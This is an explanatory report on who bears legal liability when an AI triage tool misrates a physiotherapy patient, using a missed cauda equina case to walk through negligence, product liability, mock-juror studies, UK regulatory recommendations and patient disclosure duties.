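Under the ordinary "but for" test of causation, a patient must show, on the balance of probabilities, that she would have avoided the injury if the breach had not happened. Here, the woman must show that she would have gone to hospital, had a scan and an operation in time, and kept control of her bladder if the physiotherapist had rejected the rating.

The case may depend on when the woman's symptoms began. *Physiotherapist's Management of Suspected Cauda Equina Syndrome in the United Kingdom* reports wide agreement that patients with acute cauda equina syndrome need surgery within 48 hours of their symptoms appearing. If her bladder trouble started on the morning she filled in the form, and the physiotherapist approved the rating that afternoon, she has a strong argument. If it started four days earlier, the trust would argue that the damage was already permanent.

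Defendants sometimes win on causation. 1 Crown Office Row's *Successful defence of cauda equina claim* (2026) reports a 2026 High Court case in which a trust admitted that it should have scanned a woman who came to its emergency department with urinary symptoms. She could not prove that earlier surgery would have helped, because a scan the next day showed no compression of the cauda equina. In the 2024 trial described in NHS Resolution's *Case of note*, the trust also argued that the claimant had never had cauda equina syndrome. Damages were to be £300,000 if the trust was liable.

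Patients generally get no compensation for losing a chance of recovery that was below 50%. If the evidence shows that prompt surgery would have given the woman a 40% chance of normal bladder function, her claim for that injury fails, even if there was a clear breach of duty. This rule is not specific to AI, but it explains why an alarming error by a tool can lead to no payment.

Causation is harder to prove when the claimant argues that the clinician should have used an AI tool differently. Clyde & Co points out that it may be difficult to reproduce what the AI would have generated if used properly. If the woman's lawyers argued that the form should have asked a better question, someone might have to rerun the version of the tool in use that day, which the manufacturer may have replaced several times since. It would be simpler to argue that any competent person reading her answers would have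 sent her to hospital.

When harm has several causes, courts sometimes accept that a breach made a "material contribution" to an injury without proof that the injury would not have happened without the breach. According to Mishcon de Reya, this applies where several parties' breaches of duty contributed to the same harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this approach could not apply to AI.

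The woman in the worked example may not need it. She would have reached hospital if the tool had rated her correctly or the physiotherapist had corrected the rating, so both failures pass the "but for" test. It could help if the wrong rating delayed her treatment by 12 hours, a hospital then delayed it by another 12, and doctors could not say which delay destroyed the nerves.

If the patient had ignored the rating, gone to hospital that evening and recovered fully, she would have little or no loss to claim for, though HCPC could still investigate the approval. Compensation for permanent disability can be very large. JMW's *Physiotherapist's negligence causes permanent cauda equina syndrome* describes a woman of 49 who received £3.75 million after a physiotherapist failed to send her to an emergency department. She lost control of her bladder and bowel, largely depends on a wheelchair, lost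 her job and needs a home on one floor. She claimed against the hospital trust responsible for the physiotherapist.

A court can reduce damages if the patient was careless too. The Taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route knowing it is dangerous. A patient who ignored a clear instruction to go to hospital if her groin became numb might lose part of her damages, but one who trusted a rating of "self-management" did what the service told her to do.

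### The employer

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. If the physiotherapist carelessly approved the rating, the trust is liable, just as it would be for a careless examination in a clinic. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI tool itself, because it is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong.

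That could leave a gap where the tool was wrong but the physiotherapist took reasonable care. The final version of the statement partly fills this gap. An NHS trust has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, which means it can give the work to somebody else but remains responsible for whether it is done with proper care. The Taskforce concludes that a trust cannot escape liability by blaming the company that developed a defective tool. Mishcon de Reya interprets this as applying even if the trust was not negligent in allowing the tool's use.

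Courts might not go that far. In *Woodland* (2013), which set out the modern criteria for these duties, the Supreme Court made the defendant answer for a contractor's negligence, but not for every bad outcome. If a triage tool misses a rare symptom even though its developers took reasonable care, there may be no negligence for the trust to answer for. The patient would argue that the rating was substandard care whoever or whatever produced it, and a judge might agree.

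A provider can also be negligent in its own right, for example by buying a tool that nobody had tested on patients with back pain, or by giving a physiotherapist 15 minutes to approve 40 ratings. Such a claim doesn't require proof that the physiotherapist did anything wrong, and it may be the woman's best argument in the version where the screen hid the patients' words.

A trust that has paid compensation can try to recover some of it from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer agreed by contract to cover such losses, the trust can claim under that contract. Otherwise, it can ask a court for a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, provided the manufacturer was also liable for the harm. Either route will recover little if the manufacturer is insolvent, and can be difficult if it is based abroad.

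In a small private clinic, one person may be the clinician, the employer and the buyer of the software. A physiotherapist who owns the practice and adds an AI triage form to its website is responsible for both choosing the tool and checking its ratings.

### The manufacturer and defective software

A claimant who sues the manufacturer in negligence must prove that it was careless, probably with documents that only the manufacturer has. Identifying the right company can also be difficult. Capsticks' *AI Arriving?* lists data providers, software developers, AI developers, integration specialists and suppliers as possible defendants, alongside the clinician and the hospital.

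According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce thinks that the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. Adding a physiotherapist's approval can therefore shift liability from the developer towards the clinician and employer, which is one reason critics worry about clinicians becoming liability sinks.

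The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes the producer of a defective product strictly liable for injuries the defect causes, so an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. This rule would help the woman, because a triage tool that sends home people with new bladder trouble is surely less safe than patients expect.

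However, the Act applies to goods. The Taskforce thinks it covers AI built into a physical product, such as a robot, but is unlikely to cover pure software. A wearable sensor that measures how a knee bends would probably count as a product, including the AI inside it, but a phone app that made the same measurement with the phone's camera probably would not. A web-based triage form and a chatbot are also pure software, so the woman probably cannot use the Act.

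Reform is under way but slow. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Commission, which recommends changes to the law in England and Wales, has now published a consultation paper. The Law Commission's *Product liability* says the Commission proposes to keep the existing defences but update them for digital products.

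It also proposes changing the final deadline for claims, currently ten years after the producer supplied the product, though Parliament would still have to legislate. The deadline would restart after a producer substantially modified the product, and would extend to 25 years for harm that takes a long time to appear. The restart would matter for software, which producers keep changing after selling it.

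The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes inside a device or over the internet. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. Manufacturers can be liable for defects they introduce through updates.

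According to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime?*, EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies to products that go on the market after that date. So a patient in Dublin could have a strict-liability claim against the maker of a new triage tool, while a patient in Liverpool with the same injury from the same tool probably would not. The directive does not deal with the physiotherapist's own negligence. The EU dropped a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier.

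### Following or rejecting the advice

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked through what happens when AI advice is right or wrong and a doctor follows or rejects it. They wrote about American law, but their analysis transfers fairly easily to the back-pain example:

| AI advice | Physiotherapist's response | Example | Likely legal result |
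|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Follows it | The tool recommends emergency care and the patient goes to hospital | No harm from the decision, so no claim |
| Correct | Rejects it | The tool recommends emergency care and the physiotherapist books a routine appointment | Liability if the care was below standard and caused harm |
| Incorrect | Follows it | The tool recommends self-management and the physiotherapist approves it | Liability if the care was below standard and caused harm |
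| Incorrect | Rejects it | The tool recommends self-management and the physiotherapist sends the patient to hospital | No harm from the decision, so no claim |

Harm arises in the two middle rows, where the result depends on the care the patient received, not on whether the AI was right. For this reason, Price and colleagues also separated advice that matches standard care from advice that departs from it. For example, a tool might recommend exercises for what looks like ordinary knee pain, as nearly every physiotherapist would, when the cause is a rare tumour. The advice would be wrong and the patient would suffer, but following it would probably not be negligent.

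In the reverse case, the AI correctly recommends something unusual and the clinician gives standard care instead. The patient does worse than they could have, but the clinician is probably safe from a claim. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Price and colleagues concluded the threat of liability could lead doctors to reject advice that was better than their own. They expected the legal standard to shift over time.

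English law leaves slightly more room for unusual care, because under the Bolam test there can be more than one responsible way to treat a patient. But an AI tool's recommendation is not a body of professional opinion, so a physiotherapist who follows unusual advice from one still needs other physiotherapists, or good evidence, to support it.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Price and colleagues' analysis implies that standard care is the legally safe choice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether ordinary people agree. In March 2020, American adults each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times higher, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed her.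 Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses after excluding people who failed comprehension checks.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts appoint medical experts whose opinions are often decisive. Higher scores mean that people thought the decision more reasonable:

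| AI advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

All three groups were hardest on the doctor who rejected standard advice. But a doctor who rejected the unusual dose and gave the standard one scored no better than a doctor who accepted the unusual dose. That doesn't fit the idea that standard care is always the safest choice.

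Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a replication. They found the same pattern, but the effect was much smaller. The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI by then, though the two studies also recruited their participants differently.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied a situation closer to the back-pain example, in which a clinician misses something. They showed more than 1,300 members of the public two hypothetical lawsuits, one against a radiologist who missed bleeding in the brain and one against a radiologist who missed an abnormality in the chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). They varied whether AI was involved, whether it spotted the problem, and whether participants learned its error rate.

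In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When the AI had missed the bleed and participants also learned how often its negative results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. People seem more forgiving of a person's mistake when they know how often the tool makes the same one.

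The order of work also affected how many people blamed the radiologist. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up study with 282 participants, compared radiologists who dismissed a correct AI warning. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants blamed a radiologist who looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and 53% blamed one who looked at it twice.

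These experiments suggest that ignoring a correct warning will look bad after a patient has come to harm, and that showing evidence of independent thought helps. There is no obvious reason why these findings wouldn't apply to physiotherapists. But none of the experiments included a physiotherapist, a triage list or a patient whom nobody had examined. Unlike a radiologist, who has the scan, a physiotherapist may have only the AI tool's rating.

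The results are also little help in predicting who would win a clinical negligence claim in England, where a judge hears experts from both sides and decides without a jury. The German doctors are therefore the most relevant group, but they rated one paragraph about chemotherapy and had no evidence to examine. In the United States, a physical therapist could face a jury, so the findings matter more there.

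### Who pays

NHS trusts in England belong to the Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts, a state-backed scheme run by NHS Resolution. *Why do orthopaedic surgeons get sued?* confirms that the scheme covers trust staff. A similar state scheme covers NHS work in GP practices, including the work of first contact physiotherapists, and the other UK nations have their own arrangements. NHS employers do not normally try to recover compensation from the clinician. For an NHS physiotherapist who approves a wrong AI rating, HCPC action is therefore a much greater risk than having to pay compensation.

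A private hospital or clinic needs its own malpractice insurance for claims by patients, because employers' liability insurance covers staff who get hurt at work. Self-employed physiotherapists must also arrange cover, because the law requires registrants to have indemnity for their practice. Many use the scheme that comes with membership of the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy.

Under that scheme, the policyholder is the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy, not the member, according to the Society's *Understanding indemnity insurance*. The policy covers malpractice claims for work within the scope of physiotherapy. This includes digital and virtual services, with some overseas exclusions, according to the Society's *Professional Liability Insurance (PLI)*.

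The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy says that its members' insurance policy "does not currently specifically address AI", but that it considers AI use to be within the scope of physiotherapy practice. This is reassuring for a physiotherapist who uses a chatbot to draft an exercise plan, checks it and makes a mistake. A clinic owner whose website triages patients automatically has less reassurance, because the scheme covers claims arising from a member's individual physiotherapy work, and an insurer could argue that the fault lay in running a piece of software. The main scheme also excludes cyber insurance, which the owner might need if the tool leaked patients' data.

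Browne Jacobson's *AI liability in healthcare updates from UK Jurisdiction Taskforce* reports that many other policies also do not mention AI, although some insurers now expressly include or exclude it. Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors and other clinicians, introduced a specific policy on AI and robotics in December 2025 (*New policy*, 2025). Until the Chartered Society's insurer does the same, a clinic owner should get written confirmation that the policy covers an AI triage form before letting patients use it.

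## Should the clinician bear the blame for an AI tool's error?

Liability law determines who pays for the injury to the woman in the worked example, but not whether the physiotherapist who approved her rating deserves the blame for a mistake that began in software.

### The liability sink argument

A liability sink is a person who takes the legal blame for a system's failure without having had real control over it. The person absorbs blame much as a heat sink absorbs heat from a computer's processor. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), a British group that includes doctors, safety engineers and a lawyer, applied the term to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*.

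Lawton and colleagues are concerned about the usual design, in which software makes a recommendation and a clinician accepts or rejects it. They argue that this can reduce the clinician to a sense check on the software, even though the clinician seems to be in charge and the law still treats the decision as the clinician's own. They also worry about the distress of clinicians who have had a part in harming someone. Patients lose out too, because a clinician who is busy checking a recommendation is less able to find out what the patient wants.

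Lawton and colleagues would prefer to divide the work differently. In triage, for instance, the software could highlight every mention of bladder trouble and leave the rating to the physiotherapist.

In a 2019 article on "moral crumple zones", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

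One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A control panel light suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. The operators and pilots did make mistakes, but public accounts concentrated on these and gave less attention to the designs that had made them likely.

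### How well it fits physiotherapists

The argument against blaming physiotherapists who approve an AI tool's triage ratings is that they cannot inspect how the software reached the ratings, did not choose the software and do not decide how fast they work. Some of these objections are stronger than others.

Physiotherapists already rely on equipment they cannot inspect. If a faulty scanner hides a fracture, nobody blames the physiotherapist who relied on the scan. An AI rating is different because the service has asked the physiotherapist to approve it, which implies that they have some way of judging it. They can do so without understanding the model if they can read the patient's own words. Not knowing how the software works is therefore a good excuse only when the physiotherapist has no other way to check the output, either because the screen hides the patient's words or because the output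 is a prediction, such as a 30% risk of re-injury, that no clinician can check by looking at the patient.

How much choice physiotherapists have over the AI tools they use varies a great deal between jobs. A physiotherapist employed by a trust probably had no part in buying the triage tool. One who opens a free chatbot to draft an exercise plan has chosen it personally, and a clinic owner chooses the tool, the screen layout and the length of the list.

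The most persuasive complaint is about pace. A physiotherapist with 15 minutes to review 40 ratings has about 22 seconds for each, however conscientious they are. People who check software's answers also tend to accept them (automation bias), and hurrying is unlikely to help. The physiotherapist can report the problem, as the HCPC requires, but if they stop approving ratings, 40 people wait longer, and one of them may have cauda equina syndrome.

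So far, the liability sink is mostly a prediction. There are no UK judgments to test it against, and nobody has counted how often clinicians take the blame for software. "Liability" is also an awkward word for NHS staff, who risk professional and personal blame more than having to pay compensation. Self-employed physiotherapists are more exposed to claims in their own name, but they often choose the tool themselves, so they tend to have the best chance of avoiding the problem.

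### The case for one responsible person

A patient who has been harmed usually wants to know who made the decision. The political scientist Dennis Thompson argued in 1980 that when many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. He called this "the problem of many hands". Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), and added that people can use the computer as a scapegoat.

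The worked example shows how this could happen. The manufacturer responds to the woman's complaint by saying that a physiotherapist approved the rating. The trust says it bought a registered product and had a clinician check the output, and the physiotherapist says the trust designed the process. All three statements are true, but the woman still has no explanation.

Making the clinician answer for the decision avoids this, because the clinician can be identified by name and registration number and has a duty to explain what happened. People who expect to have to justify a decision may also read more carefully before they approve it. Clinicians have always had to act on imperfect information, and a colleague's misleading letter has never excused a bad decision when the patient plainly needed hospital care.

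Organisations that broadly favour shared responsibility also worry about vagueness. Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* identifies the biggest risk as poorly defined responsibility rather than sharing itself. The network, which helps the NHS in England adopt new technology, wants explicit and non-overlapping accountability for manufacturers, NHS England, providers and clinicians. In *Our response to the national commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety in England, does not think any one organisation can manage the safety of AI, but it also wants clear lines of accountability.

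### Answering to the patient and taking the blame

The patient needs one identifiable person to answer to her, but this doesn't have to be the physiotherapist who clicked "approve", and whoever it is doesn't have to take the blame. A trust could give the job to a senior clinician, who would explain what happened, apologise and later tell the patient what had changed. The senior clinician could also demand the software's logs from the manufacturer, whereas the physiotherapist may not know whom to ask.

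The incentive argument also has limits. Fear of a sanction can make a physiotherapist read a patient's account more carefully, but only if the account is on the screen and there is time to read it. Blaming the physiotherapist also reduces the pressure on everyone else. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The manufacturer of a triage tool can add a compulsory question about bladder function once for every patient at every service. Without that question, physiotherapists would have to notice the omission on each form.

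The Health Innovation Network is right to want explicit duties, but it goes too far in wanting them not to overlap. Good safety systems have overlapping duties on purpose, so that a mistake has to get past more than one safeguard. If the physiotherapist could read the woman's symptoms and approved the rating anyway, both the tool and the physiotherapist failed, and the manufacturer's fault does not excuse the physiotherapist.

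Physiotherapists should therefore answer for what they could see and change in the time they had, which is a narrower responsibility than approving a list might suggest.

Doctors' organisations have reached similar conclusions. In the United States, Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association has assigned distinct responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations. The association represents doctors, who would benefit from this division, so its support is weak independent evidence.

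### What the National Commission heard

The UK's main attempt to work out who is responsible for healthcare AI is the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, launched it in September 2025 as an independent advisory group. Alastair Denniston, a hospital eye specialist, chaired it, and Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, was deputy chair. According to the minutes of its second meeting, members agreed that unclear liability was a significant barrier to using AI in healthcare.

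The call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 761 responses, about two-thirds of them from individuals. Overall, 73% disagreed that current regulation was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's health technology news report *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Among patients and the public, the figure was 81%, according to the official summary of the responses (MHRA, 2026).

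People who answer a government consultation usually have a complaint or a commercial interest, so the differences between groups are more useful than the percentages themselves, which do not measure what the public or the professions think. Among patients and members of the public, 75% considered existing liability law unfit for AI, compared with 50% of healthcare professionals. Another 36% of the professionals thought the law worked in most cases but had gaps, as did 62% of industry respondents. Only 14% of industry respondents thought the law was sufficient. The companies had the mildest criticisms, perhaps because the current law suits them reasonably well.

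The call for evidence also asked who should be liable when a clinician overrides a correct AI tool or follows an incorrect one. Respondents disagreed. Some chose the clinician because the clinician makes the final decision about a patient. Others chose the provider that put the tool into use, or the manufacturer, which has to keep its product safe after selling it. One healthcare professional wanted liability to depend on control and reasonable reliance, "rather than defaulting to individual clinicians".

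Respondents agreed more about human oversight. Patients expected a clinician to check AI-informed decisions, professional bodies wanted to preserve clinical judgement, and industry supported keeping a person involved. Many also wanted to spread liability beyond the clinician. Wanting both is reasonable, but if a service requires a clinician's approval to satisfy patients and gives the clinician no time to check the AI's output, it creates the liability sink that other respondents feared.

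### The September recommendations

According to the foreword to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), people wanted reassurance that accountability would remain clear and that someone would act on their concerns. The commission, which published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, proposed a shared-responsibility model in which manufacturers, providers, professionals, regulators and other parts of the health system would each have distinct responsibilities for keeping AI safe throughout its use.

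The commission wants to achieve this partly through contracts between AI manufacturers and providers, which should set out both sides' risk controls and regulatory commitments. HTN reports that the commission hopes to prevent frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support. For a triage tool, the contract could require the manufacturer to warn the provider before each update and to hand over logs after an incident. It could also require the provider to limit how many ratings one person approves in an hour.

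This could help a great deal, but the physiotherapist is not a party to the contract and may never see it. A trust would have to turn the contract's promises into local procedures and show those to staff. A clinic with two physiotherapists has little power to negotiate and will probably have to accept the manufacturer's standard terms.

A more modest recommendation, on compensation, is that the Department of Health and Social Care should bring together organisations from across the UK to ensure that patients can get redress if their care falls below what they could reasonably expect. That wording is close to the existing test for negligence, so it may not help someone injured by a tool that its manufacturer tested properly and a physiotherapist used with care. A no-fault scheme could help them. New Zealand already compensates people for many treatment injuries without proof of negligence.

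Medical Protection welcomed the commission's recognition that clinicians could become liability sinks, and agreed that they should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. But it called the lack of specific recommendations on updating product liability law "disappointing". It argued that clearer law would encourage developers to design safer products and protect doctors from blame for software errors.

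Medical Protection helps to pay claims against its members, so it would save money if manufacturers paid more of them. Its argument still has merit, because strict liability probably doesn't cover pure software, and the clinician is much easier to identify and sue than the manufacturer. The Law Commission's separate review of product liability may explain why the National Commission did not address the subject. Even a good reform would not affect HCPC investigations, which do not depend on whether a manufacturer is liable.

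### The government's response

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. According to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), the response sets out initial next steps for each. Acceptance does not change anyone's legal duties, and most of the detail is still to come. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives the timetable:

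| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| By December 2026 | Draft MHRA guidance on managing changes to AI devices |
| By spring 2027 | A full plan with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations |
| During 2027 | MHRA consultation on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them |

The MHRA is also starting a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory approaches with developers and healthcare organisations. This phase concerns monitoring AI devices after services start using them, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). Such monitoring matters for triage because a tool can pass its initial tests and still perform badly on a particular service's patients.

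MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026) says the recommendations could give staff clearer responsibilities, stronger training and better evidence about AI tools. NHS Resolution has published guidance for NHS organisations on how its indemnity schemes apply to AI. Neither document gives physiotherapists a new defence if something goes wrong.

### Medical device rules

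Manufacturers and providers already have safety duties, whether or not the recommendations are adopted. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. A tool used to decide how urgently someone with back pain needs care would probably qualify. If it does, the manufacturer must show that it meets safety and performance requirements before selling it.

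A device's risk class determines how much outside scrutiny it gets. For most devices in Class I, the lowest, the manufacturer declares that the product complies and registers it with the MHRA. An independent approved body must assess devices in higher classes. Many AI products are self-declared Class I devices, and HTN reports that the commission found this limits understanding of their risks and benefits. A triage tool advertised as "MHRA registered" may therefore not have been examined by anyone outside the company.

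EU rules are stricter on this point. The EU's 2017 device regulation generally places software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, so a new triage tool would normally need an independent assessment before a clinic in Dublin could use it. A clinic in Liverpool might be able to use the same tool with only the manufacturer's own declaration that it meets the requirements.

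The manufacturer's duties continue after the sale. Rules in force in Great Britain since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA, usually within 15 days. Physiotherapists can also report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. The MHRA found in the call for evidence that some healthcare professionals did not realise the scheme covers devices, and that others blamed their workload for under-reporting.

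Some tools fall outside these rules. The MHRA does not regulate voice scribes as devices if they only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A general-purpose chatbot is usually outside the rules too, because its manufacturer does not offer it for a medical purpose.

### The NHS clinical safety standards

Two further standards cover health software in the NHS in England. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that put the software into use. Major editions of both date from 2018, but NHS England has had them under review, so manufacturers and providers should check which edition is current before starting work.

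Under DCB0129, the manufacturer identifies how its software could harm patients, estimates how severe and likely each kind of harm is, and reduces the risks. It records these risks in a hazard log and explains in a clinical safety case report why it considers the product acceptably safe. Under DCB0160, the provider does the same for its own service. It has to consider the manufacturer's evidence and then look for local hazards, such as a short-staffed team or many patients who don't read English well.

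One hazard would be the triage tool rating someone with new bladder symptoms as suitable for self-management. Possible causes include a form with no direct question about the bladder and software that misreads free text. The harm is permanent incontinence, so the severity is high even if the error is rare. The manufacturer could make the bladder question compulsory and send anyone who answers "yes" straight to an emergency message, without involving the AI. The provider could make sure the reviewer sees the patient's words.

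A manufacturer might also write in the hazard log that "a physiotherapist reviews every rating". A liability sink can begin this way, because the entry lowers the recorded risk by giving work to someone who had no part in writing it. Before relying on this review, the provider should check whether a physiotherapist can catch the error in the time available, for instance by adding invented cases with red flags to a test list. If reviewers miss them, the review is not an adequate safeguard and the provider needs another one.

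Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer to lead this work. The officer has to be a registered clinician with suitable experience and training in managing clinical risk, so a physiotherapist can do the job. The officer is a good person for colleagues to approach with concerns about a triage tool. But an officer who signs the safety case without the power to delay a launch or withdraw a tool could also become a liability sink. Senior managers have to provide enough staff and time, and they should answer for the decision to go ahead.

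These standards help less outside the NHS. A private physiotherapy clinic with no NHS patients is probably not bound by DCB0160, and its owner may have no safety officer to consult. Digital Health's *We need to ensure that AI in healthcare is safe* points out that the "deployer", who must understand how AI fits into clinical work and check its quality, could be a clinician or a provider. Writing even a two-page hazard log would make the owner of a small clinic think about what happens when the form misses a red flag.

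### Who should answer for which failure

The table below assigns each foreseeable failure to whoever had the information, authority and time to prevent it. Answering for a failure means explaining it, correcting its cause and accepting any deserved sanction. Several rows can apply to one injury, and a court may divide liability differently. Patients shouldn't have to work out which row applies, so the provider should give each patient one named contact.

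| Foreseeable failure | Who can prevent it | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses a red flag that it was designed to detect | Manufacturer, through testing and design | Manufacturer |
| The form does not ask about bladder or bowel function | Whoever writes and approves the questions | Manufacturer or provider, depending on who controls the form |
| The service uses the tool on patients it was not designed for | Provider, by checking the intended use | Provider |
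| An update makes the ratings worse | Manufacturer, by testing it; provider, by monitoring results | Manufacturer, and also the provider if it ignored signs of trouble |
| The reviewer's screen hides the patient's own words | Manufacturer, in the design; provider, before launch | Both |
| The reviewer has too little time to read the cases | Provider, by limiting the list | Provider |
| The physiotherapist can read clear red flags, has time to act and approves the rating anyway | Physiotherapist | Physiotherapist |
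| The physiotherapist uses an unapproved chatbot for a clinical decision | Physiotherapist; provider, through clear rules and training | Physiotherapist, and also the provider if it knew and did nothing |
| A scribe omits a symptom and the physiotherapist signs the note unread | Physiotherapist, if there is time to check | Physiotherapist, or the provider if it left no time |
| The physiotherapist notices a repeated fault and tells nobody | Physiotherapist | Physiotherapist |
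| Staff report a fault and nothing changes | Provider and manufacturer, once they know | Whichever of them received the report and failed to act |

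## What must patients be told, and what can they ask to have explained or reviewed?

The woman with back pain may never learn that software rated her form. If the message telling her to manage at home carries only the trust's logo, she would reasonably assume that a physiotherapist read her answers and chose the advice.

Disclosure means telling a patient that the service uses AI and what it uses it for. Consent means getting her agreement to care once she knows the risks and alternatives. Explanation means telling her why her answers led to a rating of self-management. A service can do one of these and neglect the others. For example, if it only writes "we use AI to sort referrals" on the form, it has disclosed the tool but hasn't given her a choice or explained her rating.

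### What patients say they want

In March 2026, the charity coalition National Voices ran three online workshops for the National Commission with 26 people from underserved groups: 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. The participants discussed an AI scribe, a diagnostic tool and an AI triage and booking system. All three groups wanted information in plain language, the chance to speak to a person and a way to opt out. They cared more about who would be accountable for harm than about how the technology worked.

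Young people worried about AI being used without anyone telling them. People with a learning disability wanted simple consent processes, and carers feared a two-tier system in which people who struggle with digital services get worse care.

Surveys of the wider public have found similar views. The Health Foundation, a research charity, surveyed 8,000 people in 2025 and found a strong preference for being told about AI, especially in higher-risk care. A survey of 2,214 UK adults in December 2025 found triage and prioritisation to be the least acceptable uses of AI in the NHS. Support for every use fell when respondents were asked to consider it without human oversight.

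Most of this research asks people to imagine AI in their care, so it is better evidence of what they expect than of what they would do. It can't show how many would refuse an AI form if refusing meant a longer wait. People consistently expect somebody to tell them when AI is used, but this is hard to do with self-referral because the patient fills in the form before speaking to anyone. The MHRA says the commission's recommendations could bring patients clearer information and more chances to raise concerns, but they don't yet oblige a clinic to provide either.

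### When the use of AI is material

The main legal test for what clinicians must tell patients comes from *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. When a woman with diabetes gives birth vaginally, the baby's shoulders have a 9–10% chance of getting stuck. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, partly because she thought most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was left with severe disabilities. The Supreme Court held that the obstetrician should have told Montgomery about the risk.

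Under the Montgomery test, a clinician must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risks of a recommended treatment, and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the clinician knows or should know that this particular patient would. A clinician therefore can't justify failing to mention a material risk by showing that colleagues wouldn't have mentioned it either. Professional opinion still matters in deciding which alternatives are reasonable, because the Supreme Court held in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) that the Bolam test applies to that question.

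No UK court appears to have decided whether clinicians must tell patients they used AI. The Montgomery test concerns risks and options, and has little to do with how a clinician reached a recommendation. Physiotherapists don't have to tell patients which textbook they consulted. If a physiotherapist examines a stiff shoulder, asks a chatbot for ideas and chooses three exercises they would have prescribed anyway, the chatbot has added no risk worth mentioning. The American legal scholar Glenn Cohen concluded in 2020 that US consent law would not usually require doctors to disclose that AI had helped them form a recommendation.

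The argument for disclosure is much stronger if the tool changes the patient's own risk. Gait analysis software that its manufacturer tested only on people with two natural legs may misjudge someone with a prosthetic leg, and that person would want to know this before changing how they walk. If a physiotherapist advises an athlete to take three more months off because software predicts a high risk of re-injury, the athlete should know where the prediction came from.

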